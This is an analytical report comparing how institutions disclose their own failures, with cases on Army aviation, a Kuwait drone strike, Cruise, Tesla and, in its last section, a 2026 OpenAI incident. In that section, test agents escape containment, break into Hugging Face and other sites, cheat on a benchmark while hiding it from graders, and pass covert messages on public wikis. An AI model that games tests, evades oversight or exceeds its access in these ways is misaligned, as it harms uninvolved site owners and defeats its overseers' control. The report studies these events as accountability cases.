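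Both agencies also examined why the helicopter was not broadcasting its location through a system called ADS-B Out. The Army blamed improper maintenance, according to Claims Journal's *Army Report Cites Systematic Failures in Helicopter And Jet Collision* (2026). In *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation to the NTSB's members, McKenny (2026) adds that the brigade's standard procedure was not to broadcast during missions. FAA rules allow exemptions for sensitive flights. Improper maintenance therefore explains only part of the problem, because repairing the equipment will not help on flights where the crew keeps it switched off.

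The Army did criticize itself, however. It reported that many helicopters in the battalion had no collision-avoidance system, and that crews often failed to fly the minimum hours required every six months. The NTSB had found the crew in the accident qualified and current, so the Army could have left the wider pattern out of its report. The Army had also inspected about 3,600 helicopters by July 2025, long before either investigation finished.

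Families were less satisfied with how the Army handled responsibility. The Army redacted parts of the report and attributed its own failings to the organisation in general. Tim Lilley, a former Black Hawk pilot whose son was the jet's first officer, wanted to know who had allowed the risks to continue. Preventing another accident doesn't require naming individuals, and the NTSB's conclusions also concern organisations. But the Army, unlike the NTSB, can discipline Army officers, so Lilley had good reason to expect more from it.

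The Army's candour is hard to interpret because the NTSB had already published so much. A House subcommittee had also criticised the military pilots in December 2025, according to WTOP's *Congressional report critical of military actions in January crash near Reagan National* (2025). By May 2026, an Army report that denied problems with altimeters or safety culture would not have been credible. The Army's disclosure of failures it could have omitted without contradicting anyone, such as the missed flying hours, is stronger evidence of candour.

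The NTSB cannot order anyone to adopt its recommendations. In October 2026 it was pleased with the Army's progress on seven of the eight it had received, while the FAA had failed to carry out about a third of those addressed to it. One of the Army's harder problems may be finding out about near misses. Army Times' *FAA, Army failures contributed to fatal DC air collision, report finds* (2026) explains that the Army's hazard reporting programmes depended on pilots volunteering information or provided too little detail about incidents near the airport. A new safety system is due by 2030, but a lack of staff and money has delayed it.

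### "Every effort" at Port Shuaiba

On 1 March 2026, the day after the US and Israel went to war with Iran, an Iranian drone hit an American command post at Port Shuaiba, a commercial port in Kuwait, killing six soldiers and wounding 35 troops. The case shows how the Army investigated its own decision to put the soldiers there, but not how it classifies friendly fire, because the enemy caused these deaths.

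Commanders had moved the operations centre from a nearby base to spread out the forces that Iran might attack. On the morning of the strike, the troops sheltered in bunkers until a loudspeaker gave the all-clear at about 9:38, then took off their helmets and protective gear. About 20 minutes later the drone came through the roof. Radar had not detected it and no alarm had sounded.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the drone a "squirter", apparently meaning that it had slipped through the defences, and said it had hit a fortified site, according to The Dispute Index's *Port Shuaiba drone strike* (2026). The Army did not publish its investigation in the nine months after the strike. The Pentagon said it wanted to brief the dead soldiers' families first. The families received the report, and the Associated Press obtained a copy on 2 December.

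The Army concluded that "every effort was made" to prevent deaths and injuries. AP's *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026) describes nearly 400 pages of statements and other documents, including more than 50 completely blank pages. The readable parts recommend commendations but no discipline, and contain little about how to prevent another attack. The Army pointed out that every American base in Kuwait had several layers of defence against missiles and drones. The port also had bunkers and blast walls.

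Many of the soldiers' sworn statements in the same file contradict the conclusion. ABC News' *US soldiers' accounts contradict Army's finding that it made 'every effort'* (2026) reports that several soldiers had tried to get a counter-drone system for the port in the days before the strike. One said the Army had replied that it was "not a priority" there. Another said a unit had asked for materials to build protective cover over the tin-roofed operations centre but was turned down because another location came first.

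Soldiers had a warning the night before, when they saw small drones hovering over the port. They thought the drones were being used to watch how the Americans reacted. Some of the drones blew up nearby, and the soldiers had no way to shoot them down. Major Billy Key said he had reported the drones to his superiors but did not know of anyone who had acted on the report. The nearest air defence, a Patriot battery more than ten miles away, was poorly suited to stopping drones.

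Survivors' accounts have limits as well. Soldiers at one port could not know how many other places needed the same equipment, and people who have lost friends will naturally think about what might have saved them. A commander with only a few counter-drone systems may have been right to send them elsewhere. That would be a reasonable defence of the decision, but it would not show that the Army made every effort to protect Port Shuaiba. The redacted pages may give the reasons for refusing the requests, but from the readable parts, the Army's conclusion looks wrong.

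This is harder to dismiss as careless wording because U.S. Army Central, which oversees Army units in the Middle East, ordered the investigation. According to AP, the two generals who carried out the move to the port were following orders from U.S. Army Central and Central Command. Army Central was therefore responsible for investigating a plan it had helped to make, which put it in much the same position as Lieutenant General Kensinger in the Tillman case.

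The investigators still recorded what the soldiers told them, including accusations against the Army, and left much of it unredacted. Without those statements, outsiders could have compared the official conclusion only with press interviews. Major Stephen Ramsbottom, who survived the strike, has asked Congress for an independent investigation, according to Inquisitr's *Army assigns no blame in Kuwait drone strike that killed 6* (2026). Investigators from outside the Army could start with the Army's file, if they get the unredacted copy, and ask U.S. Army Central who turned down the requests and why.

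## Driverless and driver-assistance cars: Cruise and Tesla

Military units report friendly fire mainly to their own superiors. Since 2021, an outside regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required companies that put driverless cars or driver-assistance software on American roads to report crashes. Even so, Cruise, the robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors (GM), left the worst part of a 2023 crash out of two reports. In a lawsuit over an earlier death, Tesla said it could not find crash data that was on its own servers.

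### The standing order

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) applies to named manufacturers and operators. It covers automated driving systems, which can do all the driving in at least some conditions, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human driver stays attentive. A crash counts if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash began, so a company can't avoid reporting it on the grounds that the software handed control back just before impact.

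Companies have five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, involves a pedestrian or cyclist, or sets off an air bag. The same deadline applies to driverless-car crashes in which a vehicle is towed. Companies must report less serious driverless crashes monthly, but don't have to report minor driver-assistance crashes.

The five days start when the company has "notice" of the crash, which the order defines broadly. A newspaper article, a customer complaint or a lawsuit is enough, even if the company hasn't checked the facts. But the order does not require companies to look for crashes.

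A company can ask NHTSA to keep three items from the public: the name of the software version, whether the car was within the conditions it was designed for, and the written narrative of the crash. It has to justify each request and mark the exact words it wants withheld. NHTSA still sees everything, but outsiders lose the most when the narrative is withheld, because that is where the company explains what its car did. A company can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day for late, incomplete or untruthful reports, to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

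The 2025 version of NHTSA's crash-reporting order loosened the rules. Under the *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023), which applied when the Cruise crash happened, companies had to report a serious crash within a day and file an update after ten days. They now file updates monthly, if they have learned something materially new. A driver-assistance crash is also no longer reportable merely because the car was towed. The law firm Sidley, in *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, notes that some people had expected the new administration to repeal the order. In a 2026 paperwork filing, NHTSA still treated the 2025 version, which runs until April 2028, as current.

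### What Cruise knew, and whom it told

At about 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, the driver of a Nissan hit a woman in a San Francisco crosswalk and fled. The impact threw her into the path of an empty Cruise car, which braked, hit her and stopped. Its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and did not detect her underneath, so the car then started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

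The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote the fullest account of what followed, in a report that Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). At 3:45 am Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, wrote in a chat channel of 77 employees that the car had moved after the collision, apparently with the woman underneath. More than 100 people attended a 6 am crisis meeting that covered the dragging. By 6:28 staff had a 45-second video that showed it, and at 6:45 senior leaders discussed the dragging again.

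Early news stories had blamed Cruise for the crash and left out the Nissan. Cruise had good reason to correct them, and its executives spent the night trying to. Just after midnight, staff wrote in notes for reporters that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". That was an honest mistake at the time, but Cruise was still giving reporters the notes that afternoon, along with a video that ended before the dragging.

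The company's leaders had decided that morning not to update its statement. One employee described them as "leaning towards not sharing unless we're backed into a corner". *Forbes* reported the dragging on 6 October, after hearing about it from a local politician.

On 3 October, Cruise also briefed several authorities, including the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, and the CPUC, which regulates paid rides.

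| Authority | What Cruise told or showed it on 3 October | What Cruise provided later |
|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office | Played the full video over a poor connection and did not mention the dragging | Nothing further, as the office did not ask |
| NHTSA | Did not mention the dragging in a meeting, where the video cut out; sent a full copy at 1:40 pm and a written report without the dragging at 2:37 pm | A second report without the dragging on 10 October and a third that included it on 3 November |
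| DMV | Did not mention the dragging; most Cruise staff say they played the full video, but the DMV says it ended at the first stop | The full video, on 13 October |
| CPUC | Did not mention the dragging in a phone call | The full video on 19 October, with a written answer that left out the dragging |
| City transport agency, police and fire department | Played the full video properly and confirmed the dragging when officials asked | |

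What was said on the phone call is also in dispute. The analyst who took the call said in a sworn statement, filed by the CPUC (2023), that Cruise had described the car as stopping immediately and had not offered a video. Cruise's employee remembered offering one, and company messages from before the dispute give his account some support.

Cruise's staff planned to let "the video speak for itself", meaning they would play it and answer whatever officials asked. Before the NHTSA meeting, a deputy general counsel called the car's movement the "biggest issue candidly", and the team prepared an answer about it. When the video failed and nobody asked about the movement, they didn't mention it. Employees later recalled hearing second-hand that a colleague at the DMV meeting had said "we dodged a bullet".

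The written reports left out the dragging for more ordinary reasons. Cruise left them to a paralegal, who said he didn't know about it. He sent his first draft for approval to three colleagues, including the deputy general counsel who had raised the "biggest issue" that morning. The revisions changed "launching" the pedestrian to "deflecting" her, but nobody added the dragging. Before the ten-day report, he asked colleagues for updates. One thought he meant the woman's medical condition and said there were none.

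Cruise's form was wrong even though more than 100 people there knew what had happened. In the Tillman case, the man who handled the paperwork didn't know, because others deliberately kept the news secret.

According to NHTSA, Cruise's report of 3 November was its first under the standing order to describe the dragging. Cruise added the description at GM's urging, although one of its lawyers thought this unnecessary. By then the DMV had suspended Cruise's driverless permit, and Cruise had described the dragging on its blog.

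### The law firm's report

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel on 25 October, the day after the suspension. The firm's clients were Cruise and GM, so the companies under examination chose and paid the investigator. They asked it to examine Cruise's dealings with government officials, and it also looked at what Cruise had told the press. It reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, but it did not interview any of the regulators.

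The firm blamed "poor leadership, mistakes in judgment, lack of coordination", an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and a basic misunderstanding of what Cruise owed the government and the public. It found that the evidence did not establish any intention to mislead regulators.

This verdict was much harsher than the Army's "every effort was made" at Port Shuaiba, and the report quoted embarrassing messages from named executives. Its argument that Cruise acted in good faith is also reasonable. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video almost an hour before the written report that omitted the dragging, which seems unlikely if it meant to deceive the regulator. Cruise also confirmed the dragging to city officials that afternoon, and the DMV first heard about it from another agency.

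The report was less forthcoming about GM. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, pointed out that it quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length and none of GM's, although GM had pressed Cruise to disclose the dragging. Quinn Emanuel attached an engineering firm's technical analysis, but it was so heavily redacted that readers could not learn how many outside views the car's cameras captured. Smith also thought the law firm was too gentle about Cruise's dealings with the press, because its own evidence showed that Cruise had at some point begun to mislead the public on purpose. He was right, since Cruise's leaders knew about the dragging when they decided not to change the public statement.

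Cruise released the report on 25 January 2024. Prosecutors later gave the company credit for publishing the findings, but a CPUC judge had already ordered it to file a copy by 30 January. The commission settled its own case without commissioning an independent investigation, and SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian Dragging Incident* (2024) reports that it rejected calls for one.

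### The penalties

The CPUC's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) ordered Cruise to show why it should not be punished for giving incomplete information. Cruise first offered $75,000 but eventually paid the maximum of $112,500, which Claims Journal (2024) breaks down as $7,500 for each of the 15 days it withheld information.

In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million, submit a plan to improve its reporting and accept at least two years of supervision. It still maintained that its review had been reasonable and in good faith, according to the Products Liability Law Reporter.

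Two months later, Cruise admitted to the crime of providing a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence the investigation", according to the press release *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California. Cruise paid a $500,000 fine, and prosecutors agreed to suspend the case for three years if the company met their conditions.

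That admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's finding on intent. But Cruise made it as part of a negotiated deal, and a company may accept a prosecutor's wording to avoid a trial. The prosecutors also agreed that Cruise had tried to show NHTSA the full video. The admission establishes that Cruise's report was false and that a company can face prosecution for such an omission, but it doesn't prove that a particular employee set out to deceive the regulator.

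The three payments total about $2.1 million, but losing the permit probably hurt Cruise more. The company recalled 950 vehicles, stopped driverless service in every city and cut 24 percent of its staff. Cruise's settlement with the injured woman was $8 million, according to SFist.

The standing order made the federal case much simpler because it required "a written description of the pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", which investigators could compare with what Cruise's staff knew. The "complete stop" story that Cruise gave reporters on 3 October was further from the truth than anything in the written reports, but none of the three payments was for that story.

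But NHTSA learned of the dragging from the video, not from those reports. The crash also happened on a busy street in front of bystanders, and a Cruise engineer noted that people could work out the movement from footage on social media. On an empty road, the company's own recording might have been the only evidence.

### Tesla's missing crash data

That was close to the situation in the Benavides case. On 25 April 2019, a Tesla Model S ran through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was on, and the driver, George McGee, was reaching for a phone he had dropped. The standing order did not yet exist, so Tesla had no duty under it to report the crash.

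According to an August 2025 Washington Post report, the car sent a recording of the collision to Tesla's servers within minutes of the crash and deleted its own copy. When police and later the plaintiffs asked for the data, Tesla said it could not find the data. A hacker working with the plaintiffs then recovered data from the car's computer showing that the upload had taken place, and Tesla found the recording on its servers. Tesla's lawyers said the company had been clumsy but had not hidden anything.

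Large companies lose track of files, so this could be true. But the plaintiffs could disprove Tesla's first answer only because they had access to the car's computer. British officials told Matty Hull's family that no cockpit recording existed, and the family had nothing similar to examine.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for the crash and McGee two-thirds. It ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla blamed McGee, whose foot was on the accelerator, and said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. The jury decided whether Autopilot was defective and whether Tesla had given adequate warnings, so its verdict does not settle whether Tesla concealed the data.

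The standing order might have helped the plaintiffs a little. Its form now includes a field for the availability of data, so a company has to state early on whether data is available. As in Dye's model of disclosure, a company finds it harder to stay silent about evidence that outsiders know exists. But the company keeps the recording, and although NHTSA has wide powers to demand information, a victim's family has to go to court to get it. The first state laws on reporting by frontier AI developers raise the same problem of who holds the evidence.

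### Crashes that never reach the regulator

Everyone involved knew about the crashes in San Francisco and Key Largo, but it is much harder to tell how many other crashes companies miss. NHTSA gave partial evidence in April 2024, when it closed an investigation into Autopilot. Tesla mostly received crash data from its cars when an air bag or similar device had fired, and NHTSA calculated that air bags deploy in only 18 percent of the crashes police record.

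This doesn't mean that Tesla fails to report 82 percent of its crashes. Many crashes without air bags are minor, and the order does not cover minor driver-assistance crashes. Tesla can also hear about a crash from a customer or the news. The gap is more worrying for pedestrians, because a car can kill one without setting off an air bag. To turn the 18 percent into a rate of under-reporting, someone would have to match police or insurance records to Tesla's reports and establish whether Autopilot was on in each crash. Tesla holds much of the data needed for the last step.

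In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into why Tesla had filed many reports months late. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. NHTSA found that some other companies had reported driver-assistance systems as driverless ones, or the reverse, and it was still working with them on corrections in 2026.

Another reason comparisons between makers are unreliable is that a company whose cars send back detailed data after every bump will know about more crashes and have to report more. It can then look more dangerous than a competitor that relies on customer complaints.

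## OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026: who noticed, who disclosed, and when

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and announced it before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Hugging Face had its own records of the intrusion, just as NHTSA had a video to check Cruise's written reports against.

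OpenAI identified itself five days after that announcement, and in August it described the warnings its staff had missed. In September, outside researchers found that OpenAI's agents had also been misusing other people's websites. OpenAI had not disclosed this to the public.

### From the first notes to the public statement

In July the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' maximum capability. Most of the dates come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which it published on 26 August.

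| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents on an internal OpenAI service |
| About 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission, and an OpenAI team sees signs of it |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The internal service goes down under the agents' activity, and OpenAI starts an investigation |
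| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | An alert inside OpenAI leads it to stop the test |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 27–29 July | Hugging Face publishes a technical account; OpenAI updates its statement twice |
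| 5 August | OpenAI gives a talk at Black Hat, a security conference |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report |

The signs in May came from training runs, not from ExploitGym. Agents whose tasks depended on files they couldn't reach began leaving each other notes on an internal service that supplied software packages. An OpenAI team saw some of this, but the report doesn't say whom the team told. On 26 May other agents used Hugging Face credentials they had found online to set up a repository on its site. This misuse of Hugging Face accounts came more than six weeks before the July break-in, though OpenAI has no evidence that the two were connected.

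By 27 June, OpenAI's responders had traced the alert to an ExploitGym run and seen that the agents had turned the internal service into a message board. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not have to stop, and the report gives no reason.

A week later the service went down, and responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. The responders took it offline and rebuilt it with new restrictions. According to the report, on-call staff had identified the message board eight days earlier, but the leaders of incident response did not yet know about it or grasp its significance. Tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet within about a day.

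The published accounts contain no sign that the on-call staff hid anything. The failure looks more like the poorly reported equipment fault on the USS Gettysburg. Even an accurate log of an agent's error may be of little use if the person who reads it thinks the error is minor.

OpenAI wrote that "some early signals" could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) was more critical, reporting that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI also said that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This estimate may be right, but OpenAI made it after it knew what to look for.

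### How OpenAI learned that it was responsible

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which means within about five days of its start. An autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the whole attack, and Hugging Face used AI to detect it and work out what had happened. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that safety restrictions stopped the leading commercial models from helping to analyse the attack, so the company used another model, GLM, instead. eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* reported that Hugging Face did not yet know whose model had attacked it.

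OpenAI didn't know either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data.

The alert on 19 July came six days after the intrusion at Hugging Face had ended, and it was about agents attacking OpenAI's own systems. While investigating, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on another company's platform. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials after the intrusion. The best detail in OpenAI's talk, according to Simon Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), is that the company discovered it was the attacker when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the stolen credentials.

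Hugging Face also had something for OpenAI. The name of an OpenAI server had turned up in its investigation.

OpenAI published its statement quickly, the next day. But the server name makes that speed much weaker evidence of candour, because even a company that wanted to hide as much as it safely could would have come forward on 21 July. Hugging Face may not have understood what the name meant before OpenAI called, but it had the evidence and was still investigating, so OpenAI could not have counted on remaining anonymous.

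OpenAI had slightly more freedom over whether to tell Hugging Face what it had found on 20 July, and it did so that day. That counts in its favour, though a company that discovers stolen credentials would take a large legal risk by keeping quiet about how they were stolen.

### How the story changed between July and August

The first statement, in which OpenAI (2026) acknowledged its role, described its findings as preliminary. Later accounts added a great deal.

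The statement didn't say how many agents were involved, so it did not understate the number. It attributed the incident to a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release" one, but in places referred only to "the model". Readers could easily picture a single agent. A letter from House members dated 10 August, published by Rep. Greg Casar's office, still referred to "an AI agent" five days after OpenAI's talk had described many agents working together.

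The best count of the agents involved comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined part of the incident on terms that OpenAI set. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI's technical report, published the same day, gives no total.

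OpenAI probably did not have these numbers on 21 July. But its statement also left out that agents were communicating with each other. OpenAI knew this by then, because in the first hours of 20 July its staff had disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages.

| Subject | OpenAI's statement, 21 July | Its updates, 28–29 July | Reports of 26 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | None given | None given | About 1,200 on the message board and 700 in the attack, according to METR |
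| Earlier warnings | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Signs in May, the alert of 27 June and the outage of 4–5 July |
| Victims other than Hugging Face | Not mentioned | Four accounts on four services | Details of how agents used two of these services |
| Motive | To cheat on the test | Unchanged | To cheat on the test, after training that had rewarded similar behaviour |

Hugging Face's figures changed too. It first reported "tens of thousands of automated actions", as quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026). In late July, Hugging Face published a technical account that reconstructed more than 17,000 events, according to Elastic, a security software company. The two figures may be counts of different things, so it's hard to say whether the first was too high.

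One sentence in OpenAI's statement was misleading. Straight after describing the attack on Hugging Face, it said that OpenAI's security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally", which suggested that the team had discovered the attack directly. The team had first discovered later activity in OpenAI's own systems, which led it to the attack. The statement did credit Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the intrusion on its side. On 24 July, Reuters cited sources who said OpenAI had not noticed the hacking for a week (the article is listed in the references of Public Citizen's *Congressional Open Letter*, 2026). Outsiders therefore corrected the impression before OpenAI published a full timeline.

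The label "pre-release" was another mistake that made OpenAI look worse than it should have. On 28 July the company explained that the model was a research prototype it had never meant to release. The same update said that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. That was true, but it covered only Hugging Face. According to the August report, a model from the same family as OpenAI's next product, Astra, was involved in the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. OpenAI published that fact itself and noted that the model had gone through different final training.

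The 28 July update also contained the first mention of other victims. Agents had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four services. The update also mentioned, in brackets, "a few accounts" that agents had accessed during other tests. OpenAI didn't name the four services, but Quartz (2026) reported that a source had told Reuters one was Modal, a cloud computing company. The August report named Modal, said that agents had broken into a customer's application there, and quoted the company's assurance that its platform was not compromised. It identified another service only as "Organization 1".

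The accounts of motive hardly changed. OpenAI said on 21 July that the models were "hyperfocused" on solving the test, and Hugging Face's investigation supported this. Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Hugging Face had its own evidence and no obvious reason to excuse the agents, but it was on friendly terms with OpenAI. Its chief executive praised the collaboration in OpenAI's statement, and OpenAI gave Hugging Face special access to OpenAI models for security work.

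The late August report went further into why the agents cheated. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those 198 may be impossible. They made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating and for probing systems they were not supposed to touch. Some models tried to hide their cheating from the automated graders. The report showed that OpenAI's own training was partly responsible for behavior that a reader in July might have blamed on an overenthusiastic AI.

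### What the August report is worth as evidence

OpenAI's account of 27 June is the best evidence of candour in this case. It describes a serious error of judgement by OpenAI's staff, and the evidence was in OpenAI's files. METR and Redwood could not have revealed the error, because they looked mostly at the week of 7 to 13 July. Cruise, by contrast, did not tell the public about the dragging until *Forbes* had reported it.

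OpenAI was under pressure, however. On 4 August, the day before its talk, 15 state attorneys general told it to preserve all its records of the breach (Stan, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Alabama's attorney general served a subpoena on 24 August, two days before the report came out (Gold, *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). OpenAI may have expected the decision of 27 June to become public eventually and preferred to describe it in its own words. But such investigations can take years, and the company could have waited.

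Three days after the first statement, Forlini's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported calls for the company to disclose more. OpenAI first explained the events of May at its August talk, according to Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026).

Journalists still found gaps when the report appeared. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had asked the outside reviewers to look only at those seven days in July. Their review therefore excluded the signs in May, the advice of 27 June and the outage, so the public has only OpenAI's account of them. The report also leaves out who gave that advice and whether the team that saw the agents in May warned the security staff.

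Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, had led dozens of members of Congress in asking OpenAI for more information, including the logs. OpenAI replied on 31 August, and Casar called the answer "insufficient" because it did not include the logs (Casar). Publishing complete logs of a successful break-in would help other attackers, so OpenAI had a reason to refuse. But it could have let members or their staff read the logs in private.

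### The German wiki

On 4 September Reuters published the first report of a separate episode, Seetharaman and Satter's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. It described how agents had taken over DseWiki, a German site for programmers that anyone could edit. Researchers linked to Nightingale, an AI safety non-profit, found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents. The agents had used the pages to swap test answers, as well as tips on getting around OpenAI's restrictions and hiding their activity.

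The wiki had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The agents began posting there in May. They made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June, then stopped except for a short burst in early July. When a human moderator deleted their pages in alphabetical order, the agents made backup copies with names beginning "ZZZ".

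OpenAI acknowledged on 5 September that it had not disclosed the episode. It is less clear when the company found out. Two people told Reuters that officials had learned of it weeks earlier and kept quiet while they dealt with Hugging Face. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the researchers suspect some staff knew in June, because the agents stopped abruptly after people connected with OpenAI visited the site. If the researchers are right, someone at OpenAI had already dealt with one group of agents secretly passing messages when the on-call staff let another group continue on 27 June.

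OpenAI said that the wiki had nothing to do with Hugging Face and did not belong in a report about it. The agents were working on different tasks, but the August report covered other activity that OpenAI described as unconnected with the break-in, including the attacks on OpenAI's own systems and the use of Hugging Face accounts in May. The report also used an invented example to explain how agents had exchanged test answers through a shared web page, without mentioning that agents had filled a stranger's website with such messages.

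OpenAI also argued, more convincingly, that the industry has no standard for disclosing incidents like this. No American law required the company to disclose the wiki episode, and a developer cannot sensibly announce every odd thing a model does in training. But thousands of unauthorised edits to someone else's website are much more serious than a minor oddity. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, thought that some of the agents' attempts to tamper with the site amounted to hacking, which OpenAI disputed.

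Four anonymous sources told Reuters that some OpenAI investigators had wanted to look into the wider pattern but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation of the incident, but did not say whether other colleagues had.

Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, doubted that a cover-up made sense, since the evidence was on the public internet. But hardly anyone visited this wiki. The researchers found the messages about two months after the activity peaked, and they were looking only because the Hugging Face attack had made them wonder what else was out there. Before July, OpenAI could reasonably have thought that silence was safe, as in Dye's model, because outsiders did not know the messages existed. OpenAI gave people a reason to search when it disclosed its part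 in the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI may also have told a regulator before it told the public. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received an incident report about the wiki, but would not say when. Pat Ryan, a member of Congress, said that he and his colleague Casar had asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack whether it knew of similar cases, and that OpenAI had refused to answer.

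### More websites

Other volunteers soon joined the search. Satter and Seetharaman of Reuters reviewed findings from six sets of investigators (*OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*). All those they spoke to counted more than ten additional sites. Andrew Yoon, of the non-profit CivAI, counted 18, and the original researchers counted 23 credible finds. The sites included a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts teacher had set up in 2008.

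These counts are rough because the investigators relied on matching usernames, pieces of text and the obscure questions agents were trying to answer, and Reuters could not check every claim. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) examined one group's list of 14 sites and found that nobody had traced most of the new ones to any company. Most contained only a few posts. Reuters considered the behaviour closer to spam than to hacking, and OpenAI said it had found nothing else as severe or as large as the Hugging Face attack.

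Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer who hosts DseWiki and five of the other affected wikis, told Reuters that OpenAI had not contacted him. DseWiki's operator had spent hours cleaning up. Hugging Face, which had a security team and evidence that OpenAI needed, got a call within a day. OpenAI did not say whether it was contacting the owners of small websites, who had neither.

On 30 September OpenAI said it had sent notices about "misaligned activity" by its models to 100 third parties, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. These were parties whose security the models had bypassed or whose websites they had harmed. In July OpenAI had mentioned four accounts, and "a few" more from other tests. The September figure covers a wider range of problems, so the number of break-ins did not necessarily grow from a handful to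 100. But OpenAI found or disclosed most of these cases only after outsiders had shown that there was more to find. By early October the known cases also included unauthorised access to government websites in the United States and Australia.

As in the Gettysburg case, the public heard promptly about the incident that others had already noticed. The public learned of the wiki only when researchers found it by chance.

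### Letters and subpoenas

Congress began asking questions on 31 July, when Andy Ogles, the Republican chairman of a House cybersecurity subcommittee, wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive (Ogles, 2026). Two senators followed on 9 September.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation, citing "new, disturbing evidence". He accused OpenAI of withholding important details from its August report and giving the outside reviewers too little, according to *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026). He gave the company until 1 October to answer. OpenAI responded that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report.

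Hawley also called the decision to continue testing "reckless". The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* notes that the evidence for this came from OpenAI's own report. The company was in trouble partly because it had been open about its mistakes. Hawley was entitled to use the admission, but another developer might decide to publish less as a result.

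In a separate letter, Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, was more concerned with the wiki (Blumenthal, 2026). He asked for a list of every incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped containment, and every website they had used. He also quoted an OpenAI employee who told *Time* that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company. If that is accurate, the Hugging Face attack was unusual mainly because the victim was able to notice it.

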